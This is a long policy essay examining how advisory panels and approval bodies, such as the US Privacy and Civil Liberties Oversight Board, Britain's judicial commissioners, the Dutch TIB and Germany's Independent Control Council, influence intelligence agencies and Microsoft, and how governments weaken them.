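The board's second review, in February 2016, was much more positive, counting all 22 recommendations from the two reports as carried out or in progress. The Hill's *Privacy board gives high marks to spying reforms* reported that 13 had been implemented in full and nine were under way. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff-prepared *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) counted 16 (73%) as implemented, two as still under way and four as only partly carried out, including some that the 2016 review had described more favourably.

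One of those four asked the NSA for figures on how many Americans' communications it collected under Section 702. In 2016 the agency told the board that it remained committed to finding a way to produce the figures. In June 2017 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that an accurate count was infeasible and that checking who was American would itself invade people's privacy. The agencies still held that position in June 2022.

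Edward Felten, a computer scientist on the board, wrote that he could not recall an agency simply refusing like this before. He proposed checking a random sample of records. If a share *p* of all records contained information about Americans, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So if the NSA checked 600 records and found none, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the share was under 0.5%. If it found 60, it could conclude with the same confidence that the share was between 7.8% and 12.7%. Analysts would need to check only a few hundred records, however many the NSA held. That would intrude on some people's privacy, but much less than the full count Coats described.

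Some of the successes are also doubtful. In January 2014 Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which limited how agencies could use foreigners' data. The board reported on it in December 2016, but a partly redacted version came out only in October 2018, after Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, filed a freedom of information request. Savage noted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report* that the agencies were largely already doing what the directive required. One exception was the CIA, which had extended the limits to databases that mixed electronic surveillance with information from human sources. The board's two Republican members disliked this because the directive covered only the surveillance.

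Writing down an existing practice stops a later official from quietly dropping it, but it can also inflate the share of recommendations counted as implemented. The board made four recommendations in its report on the directive, and by 2022 its staff counted two as implemented. One of the two was that agencies should update their public procedures whenever their practices changed, and no agency had yet decided that it needed to. A third recommendation was for written criteria on which activities the directive covered. The staff counted it as partly implemented because of a letter that the intelligence director's office had written in February 2016, ten months before the board made the recommendation.

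Members of Congress can also overstate how much of a panel's advice they have adopted. In their brief, the eleven members claimed that the 2024 renewal of Section 702 included almost half the recommendations from a later board report. Their own table lists ten of the 26, or 38%, and several of those were adopted only in part. Congress adopted four of the seven proposals from the board's two-member minority, but only six of the majority's 19. One of the minority proposals it adopted extended the programme's uses by letting officials search the data when vetting visa applicants. When a panel publishes its disagreements, legislators can choose between the two sides and may prefer the minority's proposals.

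### The Russia report

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee writes its own reports, but under the 2013 Act that governs it, it must send each one to the prime minister before publication. The committee must leave out anything he decides, after consulting it, would harm the agencies' work. The Act sets no deadline for his decision.

The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on the threat from Russia on 17 October 2019. The agencies had already checked the text, and the chairman, Dominic Grieve, said prime ministers normally replied within ten working days. Johnson's office said such reviews often took longer. Parliament dissolved on 6 November for an election, and Johnson cleared the report on 13 December, the day after he won. But the old committee no longer existed, and the new one did not meet until July 2020. It published the report on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received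 it.

The delay mattered because the report dealt partly with interference in elections. The committee found that the government had badly underestimated the Russian threat, and that no organisation wanted to take the lead on defending democratic processes. Nobody had properly assessed whether Russia had tried to influence the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When the committee first asked for written evidence on this, MI5 sent six lines. The committee wanted the agencies to assess any interference and publish a summary.

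The government replied the same day that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and did not think a retrospective assessment was necessary. Three members of parliament later took the government to the European Court of Human Rights over its failure to investigate, but the court ruled against them in July 2025.

The committee can point to more success on the law. It had asked for new spying offences and a register of people working for foreign governments, and the National Security Act 2023 provided both. But Theresa May's government had begun work on new powers after Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, and Johnson's government announced legislation in December 2019, before the report came out. The committee probably added some pressure to a reform that was already under way. It got none of what it asked for on the referendum, where the government had no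 such plans.

### Microsoft's stolen key

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had weaker legal powers than either of these bodies. A 2021 executive order created it to review serious computer intrusions, much as investigators review plane crashes. Its members came from government and the security industry, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. But when it reviewed Microsoft, it was advising the US government, one of the company's largest customers.

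In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a digital key from 2016 that Microsoft used to sign the electronic passes for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key by 2021, and a flaw in its software let passes signed with it open business and government accounts too. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

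The board's review came out in April 2024. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and said the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. That June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem cited in the review. He said that 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that it was acting on all of them.

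Some of that work had started well before the review came out. In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to give more customers free access to the kind of activity records that had helped the State Department spot the hackers. In November it launched a security programme that included storing signing keys more securely and replacing them automatically. The board had announced its inquiry in August, so fear of its findings may have encouraged the November programme, though a theft on this scale was enough reason to launch one.

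A month after publication, Microsoft expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities such as new features. The board is more likely to have influenced these changes, because they addressed its criticism of the company's culture. But Russian hackers had meanwhile got into the email of some Microsoft executives, and the company cited both that attack and the review as reasons for the changes.

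The best evidence of the board's influence is Microsoft's correction of a blog post. In September 2023 Microsoft had written that the hackers probably found the key in data saved after a system crash. In November it admitted to the board that it had no evidence of this, but it left the post unchanged. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, as the board was finishing its review and after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Microsoft had apparently been content to leave an inaccurate explanation in public for four months, until it was pressed by a body that was about to publish.

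### Making the organisation answer

A duty to respond obliges an organisation to answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any it rejects. Under a strict version in American transport law, the transportation secretary has 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and must explain any refusal. Agencies had no such duty to the privacy board in 2014, so the board had to rely on follow-up reviews to find out how they had responded. In October 2022 an executive order gave intelligence agencies 180 days to carry out or "otherwise address" recommendations from certain of the board's reviews, wording that gives the agencies wide discretion.

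| Report | Time from draft or submission to publication | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records, 2014 | Under three weeks from the near-final draft | No duty to reply, but the board published reviews of progress |
| Presidential Policy Directive 28, 2016 | About 22 months | The intelligence director's office replied in October 2018 |
| Russia, 2019 | Nine months | The government replied on the day of publication |
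| Microsoft, 2024 | About two weeks from the date on the review | No duty to reply, but Microsoft's president testified in June |

When an organisation refuses in writing, critics can at least test its reasons. The British government's answer on the referendum missed the committee's point that nobody had looked for evidence of interference. The NSA's reasons for not counting Americans' messages were specific enough for Felten to answer with a worked example. But neither the government nor the NSA reversed its refusal, because nobody with the power to insist took up the critics' arguments.

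In 2020 the privacy board's staff recommended that CIA analysts write down a justification before searching certain data for information about Americans. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich asked the agency to declassify the board's work, and it released the recommendations in February 2022. A month later, at a public hearing, Wyden asked the CIA's director, William Burns, whether he would make the change. Burns promised to do so within six months, and the next year he testified that the agency had done it. This account comes from a brief that Wyden signed, but the exchanges took place in open hearings. Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and could have raised the matter in private, but publication allowed him to seek a public promise with a deadline.

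### Candour and leaks

Security organisations often object that people will say less to a panel that publishes. Officers may stop writing down their doubts, companies may worry about lawsuits, and foreign services may share less if they think their secrets could appear in a report. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure what witnesses withhold.

The experience of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counts somewhat against the idea that the prospect of publication makes agencies less cooperative. The agencies knew from the start that senators wanted a public report, yet the board wrote that they cooperated fully at every step. After calling for the end of the phone programme, the board also recorded that the NSA regularly told it about important developments in the replacement. However, this is the board's own account, and the agencies were under heavy pressure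 from Congress to look cooperative. Witnesses can also be unhelpful for other reasons. MI5 gave its six lines to a committee that could read secret evidence and would have to remove anything harmful before publishing.

The two 2014 reports are reassuring about the risk of leaks. Officials checked both for classified material, and the board wrote that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations. For the second report, the agencies also declassified additional facts at the board's request so that the public could understand how the programme worked. The worst leak in this case came from a contractor and concerned a programme that a secret court had been approving for seven years.

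Organisations can redact more than secrecy requires, though. The nuclear weapons agency NNSA blacked out all of JASON's findings on plutonium, then released a readable copy a month later, so evidently not all of the redactions were necessary. An organisation that redacts a report criticising it has a conflict of interest, so the panel needs some way to challenge the deletions.

Air crash investigators have partly solved the problem of candour. They publish their findings and recommendations, but US law restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings and bars lawyers from using the investigators' reports as evidence in damages suits. Pilots and manufacturers therefore have less reason to keep quiet, and the public still learns why the plane crashed. A panel examining an intelligence agency could likewise publish its conclusions while keeping its interview notes secret and leaving out junior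 officers' names.

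## The power to refuse approval

The NSA could decline to count Americans' messages because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could only recommend a count. An approval body has more power, because an agency breaks the law if it goes ahead without the body's consent. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany each have such a body for some of their agencies' most intrusive methods, including tapping phones, hacking computers and copying traffic from internet cables.

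In all three countries, a minister or agency head approves the request before the body sees it. The signed order records what the government had planned, so the body's influence is much easier to establish than an advisory panel's.

### Britain's double lock

Suppose MI5 wants to read a suspect's messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it sends the home secretary an application explaining who the target is, why the interception is necessary and why the intrusion is proportionate to what MI5 hopes to learn. If the home secretary agrees, the papers go to a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. MI5 normally can't start until the commissioner approves too, which is why the process is called the "double lock".

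The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality rather than deciding afresh whether the interception is a good idea. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles that courts use in judicial review, and to take enough care to protect privacy. Critics worried that commissioners would therefore block only irrational decisions. The first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who headed the judicial commissioners, rejected that reading in 2018 because such a weak test would not be an independent safeguard.

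The Act sets no deadline for an ordinary review. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then drop the warrant, submit a better application or ask the head commissioner to decide. If the head commissioner also refuses, the minister cannot override the decision. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant at once, and a commissioner must rule on it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected.

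The headline British figures are a poor guide to how often this happens. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) counted just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers in 2023 and said that judicial commissioners had refused few applications. But that total includes a great many requests for phone and internet records, which officials can approve without a judge, so dividing refusals by it would not give a meaningful refusal rate. Agencies can also fix problems in an application before they submit it, and these changes are not counted as refusals.

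The commissioners sometimes refuse approval. In 2019 they rejected several police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants, each of which can cover a group of people or devices.

### The Dutch review board

The Dutch board publishes much better figures. The Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) has three members, two with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert. The interior minister approves requests from the civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and the defence minister approves those from the military service, the MIVD. The board then applies five tests:

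- The agency needs to use the method.
- The harm is not out of proportion to the aim.
- No less intrusive method would do.
- The agency will use the method in as targeted a way as possible.
- The request meets the law's formal requirements.

If the board finds the minister's permission unlawful, the agency may not go ahead. According to TIB's annual report for 2025, the board deals with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval. It can ask for more information or a presentation first, and it sometimes approves a request with comments attached, but the report gives no figures for either. Permission usually lasts three months, so an operation that runs all year can appear in the statistics four times.

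In 2025 the board assessed 4,615 requests and refused 206 of them (4.5%), compared with 3.6% the year before. More than half of the refusals involved a lack of proportionality. Some of the increase came from carelessness. Over a quarter of the AIVD's refusals and about 15% of the MIVD's were avoidable, for example because a request left out required information. The board put this down partly to the AIVD's decision to do less of its own legal checking. The refusal rate can therefore rise because requests are prepared less carefully, even if the board is no stricter.

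The agencies revised nearly 70% of the refused requests and won approval for them, sometimes by using the method in fewer cases. That left 60 requests, or 1.3% of the total, which the agencies never resubmitted or the board refused more than once. Some of the 60 targeted people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might hold information about someone who did.

A minister had signed all 60 of those requests, but the agencies could not lawfully carry them out. This is clearer evidence of influence than there is for any of the advisory panels described earlier, although the agencies may have dropped a few of the requests because they no longer needed them.

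In an emergency the minister can give permission orally and the agency can start immediately, but it must send the board a written request without delay. If the board then finds the permission unlawful, the agency may have to destroy everything it collected. The agencies used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023, so there is no sign that they are increasingly using it to get round the board. In four cases the board found that they had used it improperly, but it attached no consequences.

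### Germany's Independent Control Council

In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law under which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted foreigners' communications abroad. According to Bundesregierung (2020), the bill the government wrote in response, the court required a court-like body whose decisions are final and an administrative body that can inspect the whole process on its own initiative. Both had to have their own budget and staff. The Independent Control Council, which combines the two, started work in January 2022.

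The BND's president or a deputy signs a written order for each bulk interception measure, stating its purpose. Senior judges on the council check whether the order is lawful, including whether it is proportionate, before the BND carries it out. If they don't confirm it, the order lapses. In an emergency, one of the judges can give provisional approval, and the council must complete its review promptly afterwards. Germany therefore requires some independent consent even in an emergency, when British and Dutch ministers can start an operation alone.

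*Bedingt kontrollfähig* (Wetzling, 2024), citing the broadcaster Tagesschau, reports that the council objected to only one of the 122 measures covered by its first report to parliament's oversight panel. Newer figures are hard to find. The panel's own *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, 2025) says the panel received the council's reports in February and September 2024 but doesn't give the number of approvals or refusals.

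Wetzling describes several reasons to doubt that 121 approvals out of 122 reflect careful work by the BND. The council's rules required written reasons only for refusals, which made approving a measure less work. The law also let the BND apply in very general terms, such as to learn about "hybrid threats", without naming the cables or search terms it would use. Elisabeth Steiner, one of the council's members, wrote that the judges therefore couldn't tell how many people a measure would affect. Without that information, judges would struggle to find a measure disproportionate. Two of the council's judges decided to leave in March 2024, partly because they were disappointed with how its oversight worked in practice.

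| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | The minister can ask the head commissioner to decide | The agency can submit a revised request; ministers can appeal in some cyber cases | The order lapses |
| In an emergency | The minister acts first, and a judge rules within three working days | The minister acts first, and the board reviews afterwards | One judge approves first, and the council reviews afterwards |
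| Latest published refusals | "Few" (2023) | 206 of 4,615 (2025) | 1 of 122 (the council's first report) |

### What a refusal rate can't tell you

People who distrust these bodies tend to quote the refusal rate and call them rubber stamps. Agencies look at the same figure and say that they only submit good applications. The rate can't settle the argument, because it depends on two unknown numbers. If *u* is the share of applications that the body ought to refuse, and *c* is the share of those that it catches, then, leaving aside applications it refuses by mistake:

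refusal rate = *u* × *c*

A refusal rate of 2% could mean that 2% of applications were bad and the body caught all of them, or that 20% were bad and it caught one in ten. An agency that fears refusal will drop its own weak applications before submitting them, which lowers *u*, so a strict body can have a very low refusal rate.

Counting the applications that an agency withdraws or narrows after questions from the body, as well as those the body refuses, helps show the body's influence. In a made-up example, an agency submits 1,000 applications. The body refuses 20 (2%), and the agency withdraws or narrows another 150 after the body's questions. The body has then changed 170 applications, or 17%. A second body that refused 20 and approved the other 980 unchanged would have the same refusal rate but much less influence.

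The 17% may also overstate the body's effect. If 100 of the 150 changes only corrected a name or a date, the body made a real difference to 70 applications (50 changed and 20 refused), or 7%. And if the agency later won approval for narrower versions of 14 of the 20 refused applications, roughly the Dutch proportion, the body permanently stopped only six.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves national security surveillance inside the United States, is a useful test case because figures exist for both its refusals and the changes it prompted. From 1979 to 2012 it approved almost 34,000 applications and refused 11, or about 0.03%. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that those statistics covered only final applications. The government had altered many applications before submitting them in final form and held others back, often after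 hearing that a judge would not approve them. When the court kept count that summer, it found that 24.4% of submissions had changed substantively because of its questions or actions.

Later official statistics include modifications and give a similar picture. In 2018 the court handled 1,318 applications. It refused 30 in full (2.3%) and 42 in part, and modified another 261, for example by shortening the surveillance or adding a reporting requirement. Altogether it refused or modified about 25% of applications, which contradicts at least the simple form of the charge that the court is a rubber stamp.

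A judge can narrow an application and still believe something false in it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. Also in 2019, Britain's head judicial commissioner learned that MI5 had been breaching safeguards for storing intercepted data. Commissioners had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was following those safeguards.

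The best evidence on *c* would therefore come from checking a random sample of approved applications against the agency's own files. The inspector general did a similar check in 2020 on 25 surveillance applications. He found apparent errors in every one, although the Justice Department later judged only a handful of the errors material.

Appeals are a less balanced source of evidence. A successful appeal shows that the body refused something it should have allowed. Nobody appeals against a wrong approval, because the target usually doesn't know about it. A body that worries about being overturned therefore has a reason to approve more.

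### The Dutch complaint about speed

The Dutch agencies argued that prior approval was too slow for investigating state hackers, especially Russian and Chinese ones. These hackers often switch servers, and following them could mean writing a new request and waiting for both the minister and the board to approve it. In July 2024 a temporary law came into force for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. It let the agencies add new servers or devices to some running operations without a new request, and replaced some of the board's prior reviews with supervision during the operation.

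The CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight body, carries out that supervision, and it gained the power to order the agencies to stop using a method and destroy the data. The law also let ministers appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plans.

The complaint was only partly convincing. The board usually answered within a week, and TIB (2025) reported no delays in 2024, even though the number of decisions had risen by more than 30%. When a week was too long, the emergency procedure let agencies start straight away. But the board's figures leave out the time that staff spend writing requests and waiting for the minister, which adds up if a target moves every few days.

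In AIVD and MIVD's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), the ministers responsible for the two agencies reported that the parts of the law in use had made the agencies faster and more agile. This finding relied on interviews inside the agencies. The ministers conceded that it was too early to say whether the law had met its aims, and the TIB agreed. Members of parliament from the D66 party asked what the ministers' optimism was based on.

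The evidence is thin partly because the CTIVD was short of offices and staff, and could not fully supervise the new powers until October 2025. The TIB would not consider requests that the CTIVD was unable to supervise, so the agencies had to wait for several of the powers that were supposed to speed them up. In 2025 only 70 requests, or 1.5% of the total, used the temporary law.

The right of appeal also slowed reviews. The board refused three of the 70 requests, and the defence minister appealed against one refusal. In May 2025 the court annulled that refusal because the board had misunderstood what the permission covered and how the agency would reduce the data. The board now writes much longer decisions in case of further appeals, and some reviews have taken more than four weeks. The ministers want the next law to set a deadline.

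By December 2025 the CTIVD had not used its new power to stop an operation. In a letter published with the ministers' report, it wrote that milder interventions had worked, partly because the power served as a "stick behind the door". This is plausible, but an unused power raises the same difficulty as a low refusal rate. The claim would be much easier to judge with examples of what the agencies changed after those interventions.

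### Single operations and whole strategies

A veto works well for deciding whether the AIVD may hack a particular company this month, but much less well for deciding whether the Netherlands should collect internet traffic in bulk at all. The TIB wrote in its report on 2024 that it could not see the high expectations for cable interception reflected in the results. In 2025 the agencies tapped more access points and assigned more people to the work, but the TIB still thought the intrusion was large for the little relevant information it produced. The TIB takes this into account whenever a request comes up for renewal, but it decides on one request at a time, and nobody asks it to approve or reject the expansion as a whole.

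Ministers can also remove a general safeguard without asking the board. After a referendum on the 2017 law, the Dutch government promised to filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services such as Netflix at the start of cable interception. The temporary law exempted cyber investigations from that promise. In December 2025 the ministers announced that they would drop it for all other investigations, because running two collection systems was impractical. They said they would wait for a debate in parliament first.

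The American phone records programme is the clearest case of this weakness. The surveillance court kept renewing it, usually for about 90 days at a time, and normally heard only from the government. A proper argument about whether the law allowed the programme began only after Snowden's leak.

Refusing can also be too drastic. In 2025 one of the Dutch agencies asked to renew an operation that had run for years, this time under the temporary law. The TIB expected to refuse, but feared that stopping the operation during an appeal could harm national security. It suggested that the agency also submit the request under the ordinary law, and approved that version straight away. This was sensible if the ordinary request was lawful, as the board found. But it also shows how hard it is to end a long-running operation, and why a veto is easier to use before an operation begins.

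Governments that find a veto inconvenient can change the law, as the Dutch did. Britain has taken a smaller step in the same direction. *Policy background*, part of the explanatory notes to a 2024 amending act, explains that intelligence agencies had needed a double-lock warrant for every bulk personal dataset they kept for analysis. Under the act, a judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and the agency can then add datasets to that category itself.

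The German government cited the approval body's role to oppose another watchdog's demand for access. The BND had denied the federal data protection commissioner access to some of its files. When she objected, the Chancellery answered that oversight by the council took precedence, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. A federal court ruled that she could not sue for access, but it did not decide how responsibilities were divided between her and the council.

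The government's 2026 reform bill proposed to strengthen the council and extend its court-like control to the domestic intelligence service (Rath, 2026, *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*). But Kelber, a former data protection commissioner, argued that the reform gave the agencies unprecedented powers while weakening independent oversight (2026, *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent*). The Bundestag passed the reform on 13 November (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*).

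Changing the law to get around a veto is at least more open than ignoring advice. The Dutch agencies had to make their case in public, parliament had to vote, and the temporary law expires after four years. The government expects a permanent law in 2028, and the TIB and the CTIVD want it to merge them into one regulator with binding powers. The people who approve operations would then also see what the operations produced, which should help them judge methods such as cable interception as a whole. But they would sometimes have to admit that an operation they had approved was a mistake, so the CTIVD wants the new regulator to learn from foreign regulators how to keep approving operations separate from reviewing them.

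## Who appoints, dismisses and closes a panel

People who control a panel's membership can often weaken it by letter, without the new law that Dutch ministers needed to weaken their review board's veto. They can appoint members who already agree with them, leave seats empty or dismiss people who object. They can also cut the panel's money, withdraw a member's security clearance or close the panel altogether. The panel may keep its formal powers, but a board with a right to read secret files and publish its findings can do neither if it has too few members to vote.

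### The psychologists' task force

After the attacks of September 2001, the US military used psychologists at Guantánamo Bay to advise interrogators, and by late 2004 newspapers were linking them to the abuse of prisoners. The psychologists could lose their state licences for unethical conduct, so the Defense Department had good reason to care what the American Psychological Association (APA), the profession's main body in the United States, thought of their work. In 2005 the APA set up a task force to consider whether its ethics code allowed such work.

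The task force had nine voting members and a non-voting chair. Six of the nine worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them. The six included Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist, and Larry James, who had served at Guantánamo. Russell Newman, an APA official who attended as an observer, was married to an army psychologist who advised interrogators there.

The members met for one weekend in June 2005. They agreed that psychologists could advise interrogators but must not take part in torture or other cruel treatment. Some of the outsiders wanted to tie this rule to international human rights law, but the majority preferred US law, which the Bush administration's lawyers were then reading very narrowly. The APA's board adopted the report about a week later without waiting for the association's larger governing council, and the published version did not name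 the members.

The Defense Department soon used it. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told psychiatrists not to take part directly in interrogations. The New York Times reported that June that the Pentagon would try to use psychologists instead, because the two professions had taken different positions. The army's October 2006 policy for its interrogation advisers cited the task force's conclusions.

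In 2014 the APA hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He had the association's emails, which outsiders rarely see in such cases. In his July 2015 report, he found that the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials, especially Banks, to produce "loose, high-level" guidelines that restricted the department no more than its own rules did. The APA's main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists. Hoffman found no evidence that APA officials knew of abusive interrogations at the time, but he thought they had avoided finding out.

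Five of the people he criticised, including Behnke, Banks and James, later sued for defamation. They argued that the Pentagon had already banned abuse by 2005, so guidelines that matched its rules were not loose. The military members also did not all think alike. One of them, Michael Gelles, had objected to harsh interrogations at Guantánamo in 2002. But even if the Pentagon's rules were good, its officials had helped decide in advance what a supposedly independent panel would say about them. This is the best-documented case of legitimation because the emails show what the organisers wanted before the members met.

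The APA changed its policy slowly. In 2008 about 59% of the members who voted backed a petition against working at sites that violated international law. The council rescinded the task force's report in 2013, and in August 2015, a month after Hoffman's findings, it voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of that year the military had sharply cut back its use of psychologists at Guantánamo. Few interrogations were still taking place there, so the ban affected the military much less than it would have in 2005. Still, the military did respond to the ban, which suggests that a task force with different members could have made a difference ten years earlier.

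### Three dismissals at the privacy board

In January 2025 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had four members and one empty seat. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's inauguration, a White House official told the three Democrats to resign within two days or lose their posts. None resigned, and Trump dismissed them. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members to conduct business.

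A president can stop a board by removing enough members to leave it one short of a quorum. The board had four members and a quorum of three, so two dismissals would have been enough, but Trump made three. If all five seats had been filled, he would have needed all three. An empty seat therefore makes a board easier to stop, and a president can keep a seat empty by not nominating anybody.

Travis LeBlanc, one of the three, described the unfinished work in Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The inquiry furthest along concerned facial recognition and similar technology at airports. Others covered the FBI's use of openly available information and the teams that question travellers at the border and may take data from their phones. The board could not issue a report on any of these without a quorum.

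LeBlanc and Edward Felten, the computer scientist who had proposed a way to count Americans' messages, sued over their dismissal. The 2004 law that created the board said members served at the president's pleasure. Congress deleted those words in 2007 but didn't add that a president needed a reason to dismiss a member, so the case depended on whether the deletion implied that protection. The Justice Department argued that this reading was implausible, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

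The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to take both men back. On 1 July an appeals court suspended his order. It thought the government would probably win, because the president can dismiss senior officials at will unless a law clearly says otherwise. The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

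Slaughter lost in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal without cause, as CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reported. The trade commission's statute had expressly required a reason for dismissal, but the privacy board's never did. LeBlanc and Felten may still be able to argue that their board is different because it only investigates and advises, whereas the trade commission enforces the law.

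The case had no final outcome by mid-November. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the members. Four days later, the court considered the removal of members of two obscure boards, one of which was probably the privacy board, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

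Felten can't return even if he wins, because his term ended in January 2025 and the law let him stay on for at most one more year while awaiting a successor. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. A president who loses such a case can still keep a member off the panel for most of a term, because the courts are slow.

### A report from a board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a staff report on Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, on 2 April 2026, 18 days before the law was due to expire. Williams was the only board member named in the report. LeBlanc had also predicted that the board would be unable to report before Congress had to renew the law.

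The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information the NSA had collected under it. The FBI's searches for Americans' information had fallen by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Of the searches that officials checked from April to November 2024, 98.5% had followed the rules. The staff credited the reforms Congress had passed in 2024, but they also worried that paperwork and fear of punishment might be discouraging agents from making searches they should make.

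When a surveillance watchdog with only one member issued a report backing 702 powers, civil liberties groups objected to who had written it. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, PCLOB. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take it seriously. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it".

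The board defended itself by saying it had followed its own rules. In October 2024 the full board, including all three Democrats, had adopted a policy that let staff publish reports without a quorum, and that December it had approved the project. The report begins with a note that no board with a quorum had voted on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* welcomed the report as detailed and as a strong case for renewal.

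The critics were too quick to dismiss the facts in the staff's report. The Justice Department's inspector general and the surveillance court had both written in 2025 that the FBI's searches were improving. The staff also reported a figure unfavourable to the FBI, a rise in searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But comparing 2025 with 2023 makes the FBI look better by leaving out a more recent increase. Nextgov reported that the FBI had made 5,518 searches for Americans' information in 2024, and the number rose by about a third in 2025.

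The surveillance court had also issued a newer ruling that the public couldn't read. It renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, about two weeks before the report came out. According to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, a senator said the court had found major compliance problems. The deadline for releasing the ruling passed in September, and a privacy group sued for it in November. Until it is released, nobody outside the government can compare it with the staff's account.

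The dismissals mainly removed disagreement from the board. In 2023 three members had wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages, and Williams was one of the two who dissented. The staff limited the 2026 report to what had changed since then, which left little room for the old majority's proposal. Yet the report uses phrases such as "PCLOB assesses", as though the board had reached a view. A quorum rule is supposed to stop the remaining members from speaking for the whole board. The October 2024 policy weakened that protection, presumably to let the staff keep working while the board lacked a quorum.

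### What Congress did with Section 702

Congress first extended the law by ten days. At the end of April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate did not take it up, which annoyed some House Republicans (The Washington Times, 2026). Both chambers then agreed on a second short extension, to 12 June, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

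In June, Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats objected, a vote to start debate failed in the Senate, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008. Trump then promised not to sign any renewal until Congress passed a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote, according to *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* (Baratta, 2026).

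Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and the March approval expires in March 2027. In early December the law was still lapsed and the intelligence chiefs were asking Congress to restore it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

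The law lapsed because of arguments over Pulte and voter registration, neither of which the board could have affected, so the lapse does not show that the staff report failed to persuade anyone. The report may have reassured some members of the House before they passed the three-year bill, but there is no evidence either way.

### Closing a panel in the middle of its work

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had pressed Microsoft to correct its account of a stolen key, lost all its members in the same week as the dismissals from the privacy board. In a memo dated 20 January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of every advisory committee in his department, citing the misuse of resources. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into at least nine American telephone and internet companies and collected huge numbers of call records, and its inquiry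 stopped without a report.

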